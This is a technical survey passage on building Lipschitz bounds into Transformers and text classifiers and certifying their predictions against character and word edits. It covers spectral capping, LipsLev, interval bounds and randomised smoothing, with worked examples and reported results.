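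A head can also lower the softmax factor without becoming smoother everywhere. Suppose a token attends to two others whose scores differ by 1, and training multiplies all the scores by ten. The sensitivity of the attention weights to the original scores then falls from 0.39 to 0.0009. But for a text in which the two scores are tied, it rises from 0.5 to 5. If few training texts have nearly tied scores, this increase will add little to the penalty.

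The JaSMin experiments measured the quantity of interest after training, which the experiments on SMART, LNSR and JacHess did not. Yudin and colleagues report that the penalty reduced the spectral norm of the whole model's Jacobian and improved results under attack. The benchmarks they name, CIFAR and Imagenette, consist of images, so these results do not establish that the penalty would have the same effect on a text classifier.

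Safe radii require an upper bound on sensitivity, so even a measured drop in the Jacobian norm on test texts would not provide them. A penalty can help if it acts on a proven bound, such as a limit on how much a character edit can change the classifier's output, because training then lowers the same bound that is later used to certify predictions.

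## Building a fixed bound into the network

A hard constraint keeps a proven Lipschitz bound below a chosen value after every training step, even if this increases the loss, whereas a penalty on sensitivity is traded off against the other terms in the loss. By the composition rule, a network has such a bound if each layer has one. A linear layer can be bounded by capping the spectral norm of its weight matrix, but residual connections and attention need design changes.

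### Capping a weight matrix

Each training step changes the weights, so the cap has to be restored after each step. Spectral normalisation estimates a matrix's largest stretching factor by power iteration and, if it exceeds the cap, scales the whole matrix down. Take a cap of 3 and the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

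The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are 45 and 5, so $W$ stretches one direction by $\sqrt{45} = 6.708$ and another by $\sqrt{5} = 2.236$. These stretching factors are the singular values of $W$. Power iteration from the vector $(1, 0)$ starts with an estimate of 5, which rises to 6.672 after one round and 6.708 after two. Multiplying $W$ by $3/6.708$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.34 & 0 \\ 1.79 & 2.24 \end{pmatrix},$$

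with singular values of 3 and 1.

If power iteration stops too early, it underestimates the spectral norm, and the scaled matrix exceeds the cap. With the first estimate of 5, the scaled matrix would still have a spectral norm of 4.02. Software usually keeps the vector from one training step to the next, so one round per step is often accurate enough for training. A certificate still requires a converged norm estimate for the final weights.

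Spectral normalisation also shrank the second singular value from 2.236 to 1, although it was already below the cap. Clipping lowers only the values that are too large. Here it gives singular values of 3 and 2.236 and the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.17 & -0.83 \\ 1.51 & 2.51 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Exact clipping requires a singular value decomposition, which is slow for large matrices. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) approximate clipping with polynomials that contain only odd powers, in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (also cited as *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*). Replacing $W$ by $W - \alpha WW^\top W$ changes every singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma - \alpha\sigma^3$, using only matrix multiplications. Their "spectral soft cap" applies $\sigma - \alpha\sigma^3$, then applies $\sigma + \alpha\sigma^3$ to the result. With $\alpha = 0.1$,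 a singular value of 1.03 falls to 0.999, while one of 0.5 falls only to 0.499.

This kind of soft cap holds only if a single training step cannot raise any singular value by much. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, does not control the spectral norm of its updates. Muon, a newer optimiser, makes all the singular values of an update roughly equal, so the update's spectral norm is at most the learning rate $\eta$. Newhouse and colleagues prove that, with Muon, there is always a value of $\alpha$ that keeps the weights under the cap.

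Under Muon, even ordinary weight decay puts a hard limit on the spectral norm of the weights. Each step, the decay multiplies the weights by $1 - \lambda\eta$, which reduces the norm by $\lambda\eta\|W\|_2$, and the update adds at most $\eta$. The reduction equals the maximum increase when $\|W\|_2 = 1/\lambda$, so $\lambda = 0.1$ caps the norm at 10.

A simpler method, the "spectral hammer", resets only the largest singular value to the cap at each step. If the cap is 3 and an update raises two singular values to 3.2 and 3.1, the hammer lowers the first to 3 but leaves the second at 3.1. The method worked well with AdamW but does not guarantee a bound.

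Newhouse and colleagues compared such methods in 2,400 training runs, on small image classifiers and on 2-million-parameter Transformers trained on Shakespeare. Muon gave a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW in both settings. They also attacked two image classifiers, both about 45% accurate on clean images, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The classifier with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly as the perturbations grew, but it was also trained with a different optimiser, so the bound may not account for the whole difference.

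### Residual connections and attention

Capping weights is not enough in a deep network. With ordinary residual connections, even a block with a constant of 1 can double a perturbation. Twelve Transformer layers have 24 such blocks, one for attention and one feed-forward block per layer, which gives a bound of $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average proposed by Large and colleagues in 2024,

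$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of blocks. If every block has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole stack, at any depth. If each of 24 blocks has a constant of 2, the bound for the stack is only 2.7. At 100 per block, however, it is $10^{17}$, so averaging helps much less once the blocks themselves are steep.

The slope of dot-product attention grows with token size, so Newhouse and colleagues keep dot products but limit that size by capping the root mean square (RMS) of each embedding's entries at 1. They also divide the attention scores by the head dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{d}$, and multiply the output by ⅓. For tokens with an RMS of at most 1, attention then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the worst-token metric. They remove layer normalisation and divide GELU by its maximum slope of about 1.13.

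Kim and colleagues changed the scores instead. Their L2 attention compares tokens by distance:

$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|Qx_i - Kx_j\|_2^2}{\sqrt{k}}\right), \qquad Q = K.$$

In the earlier example with one-number tokens at 0, $t$ and $-t$, the slope of dot-product attention at the first token was 1, 67 and 6,667 for $t = 1$, 10 and 100. With L2 attention and $Q = K = V = 1$, it is 1.42, 1.00 and 1.00. The distant tokens receive almost no weight, so a small movement of the first token cannot shift much attention to them.

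The bound requires $Q = K$. This condition puts every token at distance zero from itself, so a token always gives itself at least as much weight as any other. With different matrices, a token's query can lie far from its own key and halfway between two distant keys, and the slope can again grow without limit.

Kim and colleagues prove a Euclidean bound that grows with the number of tokens $n$ as $\sqrt{n}\log n$ and does not depend on token size. The proof requires an extra multiplication by $Q^\top Q/\sqrt{k}$ in each head. For one head with $k = 64$ and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, the bound is 14 for 100 tokens and 39 for 400.

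L2 attention cannot simply replace the attention layers of a pretrained BERT, because BERT's query and key matrices differ. A classifier built on L2 attention would need at least substantial retraining and might lose much of the benefit of pretraining.

### A language model with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues first trained a small Transformer, three layers deep and 256 wide, to predict the next character of Shakespeare. With an enforced bound below 2, it reached 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29. A published baseline with six layers and no such bound had a loss of 1.47, but it used AdamW and may not have been well tuned.

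They then scaled up to 145 million parameters and general internet text. The next table compares five models' accuracy in predicting the next token. LipsFormer is an earlier Transformer design that does not constrain the weights during training. The weight cap is the largest spectral norm allowed for each linear layer, rescaled for matrices that aren't square.

| Model | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation entry |
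|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | 0.7 billion | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Weight cap 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight cap 8 | 0.7 billion | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight cap 16 | 2.8 billion | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 had just over half the baseline's accuracy. Matching the baseline took a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text. The caps stabilised training, and the redesigned model diverged without them.

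A Lipschitz bound of 10 gives a usable guarantee. If every token's embedding changes by an RMS of 0.01, the logits change by an RMS of at most 0.1. This guarantee is weaker if the RMS runs over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, because a single logit could then move by $0.1 \times \sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 22. With only two classes, a single logit could move by at most 0.14. The other model is much more accurate, but its bound is $10^{264}$, so the same perturbation could change its logits by an RMS of up to $10^{262}$, a limit too loose to be useful.

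Most of the 264 orders of magnitude probably come from attention. Newhouse and colleagues compute the bound by first limiting how large tokens can become at each layer, then using that limit to bound the slope of attention, which grows roughly with the square of token size. With weight norms of 16, a feed-forward block can make a token up to 256 times as large, and averaging with the residual path reduces this factor to about 12. By a rough calculation, a token could reach a size of about $10^{20}$ after twelve layers, but the largest activation entry in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

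Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case and that their bounds may be loose. Activation size is only indirect evidence about slopes. Measuring the Jacobian at real texts would be a more direct test.

### A lower bound on output change

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) applied spectral normalisation to BERT in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. Their method, SNGP, is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than to resist attacks. For example, a banking assistant that recognises balance and transfer requests should detect that a question about the weather is neither, but it can't if the network maps that question to the same hidden vector as a balance request.

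An upper limit on output change does nothing to prevent this. A network that maps every text to the same vector satisfies any such limit but cannot detect anything. SNGP therefore also wants a lower limit, so that inputs which are far apart stay apart. For a residual block $x + g(x)$ in which $g$ has a constant of $\alpha < 1$, the triangle inequality gives both:

$$(1-\alpha)\|x - x'\| \le \|x + g(x) - x' - g(x')\| \le (1+\alpha)\|x - x'\|.$$

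The block can cancel at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between two inputs, but this guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With twelve blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, the distance between two inputs may shrink to 0.0002 of its original value or grow 130-fold.

At each training step, SNGP updates the weights, runs one round of power iteration and rescales any constrained matrix whose norm exceeds the cap. It also replaces the usual classification layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training examples, so distances between hidden vectors directly affect the predicted probabilities.

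Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant with 150 in-scope intents, 150 training sentences per intent, and 1,500 out-of-scope queries used only for testing. They normalised only the matrix in the pooling layer, which processes the final vector of the opening marker just before classification, and set the cap at 0.95. They left the Transformer layers unchanged because they judged that BERT already preserved input distances after pretraining, and that further constraints might harm accuracy and calibration.

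The table shows results for the two changes separately. AUROC is the probability that a random out-of-scope query receives a higher uncertainty score than a random in-scope one. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also measures detection. Higher is better for both.

| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.024 | 0.897 | 0.757 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.037 | 0.922 | 0.733 |
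| Gaussian process only | 0.075 | 0.941 | 0.831 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.014 | 0.969 | 0.880 |

Spectral normalisation alone had mixed effects, including worse calibration and a lower AUPR than ordinary BERT. Combining it with the Gaussian process gave the best detection, and Liu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed competitive with ordinary BERT's 96.5%. An ensemble of ten BERT models had a similar calibration error (0.013) and a slightly lower AUPR (0.862), but took about five times as long per sentence.

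The theory only partly explains this success. In BERT's standard design, the pooling layer has no residual connection, so the lower bound above does not apply to it. A cap of 0.95 limits the distance between two outputs relative to the distance between their inputs, but the layer can still map different inputs to the same output. On images, Liu and colleagues had to raise the cap to 6, well outside the range their proposition covers, and they ask whether some other mechanism is responsible.

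SNGP also does not give BERT a Lipschitz bound, because it leaves the twelve Transformer layers before the pooling layer unconstrained. The experiment shows that a model with a hard constraint on one layer can still perform well at intent detection. It did not test the model on edited texts and provides no certified radius.

### What a constrained Transformer can represent

A constraint could reduce accuracy because no network that satisfies it can represent the right function. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, prove that one family of constrained Transformers avoids this problem, at least for functions with a single output.

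Their feed-forward layer is $x - \tau W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$. In one dimension, its slope is 1 where the ReLU is off and $1 - \tau w^2$ where it is on, so the slope stays between −1 and 1 as long as $\tau \le 2/w^2$. Their attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors $Ay$ over all the tokens $y$, multiplies it by a step size $\eta$, and subtracts the result from the token $x$. When each token is a single number, the layer's slope is $1 - \eta\,\mathrm{Var}(Ay)$, where the variance uses the attention weights. A similar variance made ordinary attention arbitrarily steep, but here the minus sign and a small $\eta$ keep the slope between −1 and 1. For example, if every $Ay$ is between −10 and 10, $\eta$ can be at most 0.02.

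This guarantee covers changes to the token $x$ while the rest of the text, called the context, stays fixed. In a BERT-style classifier, $x$ would be the opening marker, so replacing a word would change the context instead. A separate constant $C$ bounds how much the output changes per unit of change in the context, measured by how far one would have to transport the distribution of tokens. Swapping one of 100 tokens for another at distance 0.4 moves that distribution by at most 0.004, and so changes the output by at most $0.004C$.

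The theorem applies to any target function that is 1-Lipschitz in $x$ and $C$-Lipschitz in the context, with all tokens in a bounded region. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, some Transformer in the family satisfies the same two Lipschitz bounds and stays within $\varepsilon$ of the target everywhere. The proof shows that the maximum and minimum of any two networks in the family also belong to it, and that for any two inputs and any two values the bounds allow there, some network in the family takes those values. Taking maxima and minima of enough of these networks then approximates the whole target.

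The theorem applies to two-class tasks such as sentiment analysis, where the classifier needs only one output, the gap between its logits, but it does not apply directly to classifying 150 intents. It also does not establish how large the network must be or whether training can find it. The architecture alone does not enforce both limits, because the linear maps at its two ends are unconstrained and the theorem covers only the networks that comply. Furuya and colleagues add that the permitted step size depends on the range of tokens reaching each layer, which is hard to estimate in practice.

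### Clipping during fine-tuning

*Scaling Makes It Possible* applies clipping while fine-tuning Llama 3.2, a text generator with 3 billion parameters, on English sentences with systematically altered word order or grammatical markers. After each AdamW update, the method shrinks the weights slightly, clips their singular values, pulls the weights towards their starting values and clips the singular values again.

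On six altered languages, the method lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 3.8% to 6.6%. On one type of shuffled text, for instance, perplexity fell from 7.37 to 6.97. Training also reached a given loss in about 200 steps instead of 500. Clipping is one of the method's five components, and the paper does not test it separately, so the gain may come from the others.

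The results do not measure sensitivity to input changes, since the model is trained and tested on the same kind of altered text. The paper's theoretical bound for the whole model is also doubtful, because it multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices but does not account for attention multiplying tokens by each other. Kim and colleagues proved that no finite bound of this kind holds over all inputs.

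### Whether smoothness itself costs accuracy

The drop from 39.4% to 21.2% is strong evidence that tight constraints reduce accuracy. In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) report a similar difficulty with image Transformers, where training for a large margin under a Lipschitz bound strongly restricts the weights of successive layers.

A small Lipschitz constant alone does not limit which texts a classifier gets right. Béthune and colleagues pointed out in 2022, and Furuya and colleagues repeat, that any function with constant $L$ is $L$ times a function with constant 1. Dividing all the logits by $L$ therefore gives a classifier with constant 1 that predicts the same class for every text.

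The size of the Lipschitz bound affects the training loss. Suppose two texts of opposite classes are 1.5 apart and the logit gap has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The gap can then favor the correct class by at most 0.75 for both texts, which gives each correct class a probability of 0.68 and a loss of 0.39. With a constant of 10, the gaps can be ten times as large and the loss can fall almost to zero. Training under a small fixed bound may therefore sacrifice accuracy on some texts to lower the loss on others, unless the loss function accounts for the smaller logits. The model with a bound of 10 already multiplied its final logits by 8, and Newhouse and colleagues suggest that adjusting this scale during training might help.

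Two correctly classified texts with opposite labels, such as "I am happy" and "I am sad", cannot both have a safe radius of more than half the distance between them. Rescaling does not remove this limit, which depends on the data and the metric rather than on the architecture. Smoothness conflicts with accuracy when the required radius exceeds the limit.

Training constrains the bound and not the true constant, so a loose bound can also rule out networks whose true constant is within the cap. For example, a cap of 10 on the product of the norms would exclude the earlier pair of inverse matrices, although together they leave every vector unchanged. Deeper networks offer more chances for such cancellation, so a cap restricts them more. This is consistent with the good result of the three-layer Shakespeare model, though that model also had a much easier task.

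The gap between a possible token size of about $10^{20}$ and an observed maximum entry of 160 suggests that the loose bound causes much of the lost accuracy, though a tighter bound might not recover all of it. Testing this requires comparing the measured slopes of the 21% and 39% models on the same texts. If the slopes were similar, the loose bound would explain the loss. If the more accurate model were far steeper, next-token prediction would seem to require that steepness, at least in this architecture.

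Even then, the answer might not carry over to text classification, where a model chooses between a few classes instead of 50,000 tokens. None of these works trains a Transformer text classifier with an enforced bound on the whole network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues enforce such a bound on a text classifier by dividing each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, but their network is convolutional, with no attention.

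## Certificates that a prediction survives a number of edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed LipsLev for convolutional text classifiers. It uses an enforced Lipschitz bound to certify that no change of up to $k$ characters alters a prediction, and it needs only one run of the network per text. Interval bounds and randomised smoothing can certify other kinds of models, but they usually take more computation.

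### A bound per character edit

The LipsLev classifier maps each character of a text to a vector of 150 numbers. It then slides a window of ten characters (five for SST-2) along the text. At every position, 100 filters multiply the vectors in the window by learned weights, add up the results and apply a ReLU. The network sums each filter's outputs over all positions, and a linear layer turns the 100 totals into class scores.

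LipsLev tracks an edit through these layers using the ERP distance, the minimum-alignment distance from the first section. If each character is a one-hot vector and the size of a vector is its largest absolute entry, every insertion, deletion or replacement counts as exactly 1, so the ERP distance equals the edit distance. With Euclidean lengths, a replacement would count as $\sqrt{2}$.

Looking up the embeddings turns one edit into an ERP distance of at most $M(E)$, the conversion factor from the first section. The convolution multiplies the distance by at most

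$$M(K) = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \|K_i\|,$$

where $q$ is the window length and $K_i$ is the weight matrix for position $i$ in the window. The sum arises because each character appears in $q$ windows, at a different position each time. Applying ReLU and adding over positions do not increase the distance. The last layer multiplies it by at most the length of the difference between two classes' weight vectors $w_y$ and $w_{\hat y}$. The bound on how far one edit can move the gap between their logits is the product

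$$G = \|w_y - w_{\hat y}\| \cdot M(K) \cdot M(E).$$

For example, if $M(E) = 2$, ten matrices each have a norm of 0.3, and the weight vectors differ by 1.5, then $G = 1.5 \times 3 \times 2 = 9$. Each further convolutional layer would multiply $G$ by another factor. The calculation works with any $p$-norm, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested $p = 1$, 2 and $\infty$.

The certified radius under the margin rule is the margin divided by $G$, rounded down. A margin of 2.6 certifies two edits when $G = 1$. A network trained on SST-2 without the constraint reached $G = 129.1$, and the same margin certifies no edits at that value. LipsLev keeps $G$ at 1 by dividing each layer's output by that layer's factor during training. These divisions can be built into the weights after training, so the constraint does not slow down the trained network.

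### A problem with insertions and deletions

For replacements, the bound is easy to confirm in a one-layer network, because a new character enters ten windows and the changes in those windows add up to at most $M(K)M(E)$. An insertion also shifts every later character, so several old characters in the windows around it are multiplied by different weights. The published proof allows a different alignment of the two texts for each position in the window, but all ten positions must use the same alignment, so the bound appears to fail for some insertions and deletions.

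Suppose two letters have the one-dimensional embeddings ½ and −½, and a filter has ten weights that alternate between 1 and −1. Then $M(E) = 1$ and $M(K) = 10$, so one edit should change the filter's total by at most 10. In a long text that alternates the two letters, ten windows contain any given letter. Five match the filter and contribute 5 each, and the ReLU sets the other five to zero, so the ten windows contribute 25. After that letter is deleted, nine windows span the gap, and together they contribute 10. No other window changes, so the total falls by 15, which is more than the limit of 10.

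Using a single alignment throughout gives a valid constant, but it is 3.5 times as large if the ten matrices have equal norms. The published results show no sign of a false certificate. In every setting, LipsLev certified no more texts than survived a check of every possible edit, although a few false certificates could go unnoticed in these totals. Until someone repairs the proof, the certified figures are guaranteed only for replacements.

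### Results on four data sets

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained one-layer classifiers on AG-News topics, SST-2 sentences, IMDB film reviews and Fake-News articles. They averaged results over three training runs and used the first 1,000 test texts, or 50 for Fake-News because exhaustive checking was very slow there. For each data set, the table shows the norm that gave LipsLev its best result at one edit.

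| Data set | Norm | Clean accuracy | Correct after every single edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | $p = 2$ | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | $p = 1$ | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | $p = \infty$ | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News | $p = 1$ | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

On AG-News, the drop from 74.80% to 62.07% reflects real fragility, since it consists of correctly classified texts for which at least one single-character edit changes the prediction. The further drop to 38.80% comes from predictions that survive every single-character edit but that LipsLev cannot certify because its bound is too loose.

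Checking every possible variant of a text is impractical at two edits. An AG-News text can have as many as 85,686 variants with one edit and billions with two. An automated attack called Charmer left 46.47% of the AG-News texts correctly classified after two edits. If the certificates are valid, the share of texts that stay correctly classified under any two edits is therefore between 13.93%, the certified share, and 46.47%.

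LipsLev's advantage is speed. It took about 0.01 seconds per AG-News text, compared with 29 seconds for exhaustive checking. Based on the reported times, it was roughly 900 to 165,000 times as fast as the alternatives across all settings, somewhat less than the four to seven orders of magnitude the paper claims.

This speed allowed tests of 1,000 Fake-News articles at larger distances. With $p = 1$, the certified share was 88.9% at one edit, 56.3% at three, 38.5% at four and 4.3% at ten. If $G$ had to be 3.5 times as large, certifying one edit would require a margin between those now needed for three and four edits, so the certified share at one edit would be between 38.5% and 56.3%.

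### Penalising the bound or enforcing it

Another option is to penalise $G$ during training, since it is a differentiable function of the weights. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared penalties of different strengths with the enforced bound on 1,000 texts held out from the SST-2 training set. These are the results for $p = 2$.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified, one edit | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
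| No penalty | 87.2% | 0.0% | 129.1 |
| Penalty 0.001 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 37.7 |
| Penalty 0.01 | 81.6% | 0.1% | 8.8 |
| Penalty 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% | 0.1 |
| $G = 1$ enforced | 66.6% | 7.2% | 1.0 |

The classifier trained with the strongest penalty had the most certified texts, but it was barely more accurate than always predicting the more common class, which is right 55.7% of the time. Classifiers trained with weaker penalties kept most of the clean accuracy, but almost none of their predictions could be certified. A classifier that ignores its input keeps its prediction after any number of edits, so verified accuracy is not very informative without clean accuracy.

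Enforcing $G = 1$ gave a compromise, but it lowered clean accuracy by 20.6 points and certified only 7.2% of the texts. The limit of 1 per edit does not by itself require such a loss. Two unrelated sentences of 100 characters may well be 70 edits apart, so a function with $G = 1$ could give both the correct label with a margin of 35. The loss more likely comes from the loose layer-by-layer bound and difficulties in training. Going from one convolutional layer to four lowered both clean and certified accuracy, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute to gradients that shrink as they pass through constrained layers.

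### Short texts are harder to certify

On AG-News, the texts that LipsLev certified at one edit averaged 259 characters, and the rest averaged 228. On SST-2, the averages were 127 and 98. Exhaustive checking gave a similar pattern, with averages of 248 and 221 on AG-News and 110 and 93 on SST-2. Short texts are therefore more fragile in these models, and the pattern is not just a side effect of the bound.

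Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The network's design probably contributes too. The network adds up filter outputs over all positions, so repeating a passage roughly doubles the margin but doesn't change the bound on the effect of one edit.

### Interval and zonotope bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a range that contains every value each unit in the network can take, given a range of inputs. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 3. Its result must lie between −3 and 1, and after a ReLU between 0 and 1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for every logit gap. If the gap between the predicted class and every other class is positive throughout its range, no input in the starting range can change the prediction.

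For word substitutions, the starting range is a box around the embeddings of each word and its permitted synonyms. A 20-word sentence with four synonyms per word has $5^{20}$ versions, or about 95 trillion, and one calculation covers all of them. Jia and colleagues introduced this use of intervals in 2019, and it works for fully connected and convolutional networks.

The method needs the list of synonyms. If any character may replace any other at every position, the box contains all texts of the same length, and no useful certificate can cover them all. The method also needs a fixed number of positions, which rules out insertions and deletions.

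To compare LipsLev with intervals on character edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted a method that runs the early layers on every edited text, then draws a box around the summed filter outputs. At one edit, it certified 61.50% of the texts on IMDB with $p = \infty$, almost twice LipsLev's 31.37%. On AG-News with $p = 2$, it certified 29.10%, less than LipsLev. However, it took slightly longer than exhaustive checking, which gives the exact answer, so it has no practical use for single character edits.

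Interval arithmetic also does not account for how quantities are related. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, it bounds $x - x$ between −1 and 1, although the difference is always 0. Zonotopes avoid this by representing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. With $x = 0.5 + 0.5\epsilon$, the $\epsilon$ terms cancel and $x - x$ is exactly 0. This helps with Transformers, where residual connections and attention repeatedly combine quantities that depend on the same token. Multiplying token vectors and applying softmax still require approximations, which loosen the bounds further with each layer.

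Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 that used methods of this kind to verify Transformers against synonym substitutions. Several papers from 2026 aim for tighter verification of Transformers, including *Vertex-Softmax*, *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*.

For smaller networks, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (*S-GBT*, 2026) bound the effect of word substitutions by the sum of a linear and a quadratic term. The quadratic term comes from a bound on every entry of the Hessian, so the method limits both slope and curvature. They report that training with both terms improved certified accuracy by up to 23.4% over earlier methods. Their bounds cover convolutional networks and LSTMs, which process a text one word at a time.

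### Voting over texts with deleted words

Randomised smoothing does not require knowledge of a network's internals. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) delete each word of a text independently with a fixed probability, classify what remains, and repeat this many times. The prediction is the class chosen most often. They fine-tune RoBERTa on texts with randomly deleted words so that it learns to classify them.

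Suppose the deletion probability is 90% and an attacker replaces one word. In 90% of the random copies, the replaced word is missing, and those copies look the same as copies of the original text. Each class's share of the votes can therefore change by at most 10 percentage points. For $r$ edits, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states the general bound in a simple form:

$$|p_y(\bar x) - p_y(x)| \le 1 - p_{\mathrm{del}}^{\,r}.$$

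Here $p_y(x)$ is the expected share of votes for class $y$, $\bar x$ is the edited text, and $p_{\mathrm{del}}$ is the deletion probability. The right-hand side is at most $r(1 - p_{\mathrm{del}})$, so each vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.1 per word edit when $p_{\mathrm{del}} = 0.9$. The bound holds whatever the network's own Lipschitz constant is.

In the worst case, the leading class loses this share and the runner-up gains it. The certified radius is therefore

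$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p_{\mathrm{del}}} \frac{2 + \mu_{y'} - \mu_y}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\mu_y$ is a lower confidence bound on the leading class's share and $\mu_{y'}$ is an upper confidence bound on the runner-up's. With shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and a deletion probability of 90%, the radius is five words. Even a unanimous vote certifies no more than six words at this probability, or 13 at 95%.

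Huang and colleagues tested this on five data sets. Spam-assassin contains emails, and LUN and SatNews contain unreliable and satirical news. The table shows the deletion probability they highlighted for each of the five.

| Data set | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
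| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

For Spam-assassin and LUN, the median radius is the maximum possible at a 90% deletion probability. IMDB reviews are almost as long but have a median radius of only 2. Huang and colleagues explain that sentiment can depend on a single adjective or the word "not", whereas the features of unreliable news are spread across the whole text.

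Deleting more words raises the possible radius but leaves the classifier less text. At a 95% deletion rate, an AG-News text keeps about two words on average, and the vote is still right 87.75% of the time. At 99%, most copies are empty, and accuracy falls to 25.05%, about the same as guessing among four topics. *AdaptDel* (2025) develops a version with an adaptable deletion rate.

CERT-ED's certificate requires 5,000 runs of RoBERTa per text, 1,000 for the prediction and 4,000 for the radius. This took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds on a data-centre GPU. The vote shares are estimates, so the radius is valid with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the fine-tuned RoBERTa on the full text.

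Smoothing also helped against actual attacks. TextFooler reduced the accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa on IMDB from 94.8% to 8.0%, while the smoothed version had 54.0% accuracy under the same attack. Some of this resistance may be due to Huang and colleagues counting an attack as failed after ten minutes, since a smoothed model needs many runs per query and so takes longer to attack.

### Comparing words with characters

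LipsLev's radius is in character edits and CERT-ED's is in word edits, so the two are not directly comparable. But one character edit amounts to at most two word edits. For example, deleting a space merges two words, which is one replacement and one deletion. A CERT-ED radius of two therefore covers any single character edit.

On AG-News, at least half of the texts have a CERT-ED radius of two or more. Since CERT-ED classifies 93.33% of the texts correctly, at least 43% must be both correctly classified and certified against any single character edit. LipsLev certified 38.80%, with a clean accuracy of 74.80%. Smoothing therefore certifies more texts even at the lower bound, but the smoothing certificates are probabilistic and take several hundred times as long to compute.

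Abad Rocamora and colleagues reached a different result when they applied an earlier version of random deletion to the networks they had trained for LipsLev. On AG-News with $p = 2$, it certified 4.60% of texts at one edit, and clean accuracy fell from 74.80% to 48.20%. On SST-2 with $p = 2$, it certified 22.40%, compared with 14.57% for LipsLev. Using these networks puts smoothing at a disadvantage, since Huang and colleagues fine-tune theirs on texts with deletions.

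The IMDB results are harder to interpret. One smoothed network had a clean accuracy of 6.9% on this two-class task, far below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced sample. This suggests that most of the first 1,000 reviews may have the same label. If so, LipsLev's IMDB figures also describe mainly one class.

Smoothing also extends to large language models. *CluCERT* (2025) counts modified tokens by comparing texts position by position, so the count does not cover insertions.

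### Obstacles for fine-tuned Transformers

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, still describes LipsLev as a first step for text. Extending LipsLev's approach to a fine-tuned BERT would require a bound for every stage from the edited characters to the logits.

A tokenizer can turn one character edit into several token edits. BERT's tokenizer splits a text at spaces and punctuation before it divides words into tokens, so a changed letter usually affects only the tokens of one word. But if a typo splits a word that was a single token into eight pieces, it counts as eight token edits. The effect of a character edit is harder to bound for tokenizers that can merge characters across spaces, because the edit may also change the tokens of neighbouring words.

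A Transformer can avoid the tokenizer by reading characters directly, as the LipsLev network does. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that Transformers perform poorly on character-level classification, and such a model would also lose BERT's pretraining.

Converting token edits into distances between embeddings raises another problem for BERT, which adds a position vector to every token. After an insertion, the ERP distance can match each later token with its shifted copy, but their position vectors differ. If neighbouring position vectors are 0.1 apart and 100 tokens follow the insertion, these differences add 10 to the distance, which may be much more than the inserted token contributes. LipsLev's convolution has no position vectors, so it avoids this problem.

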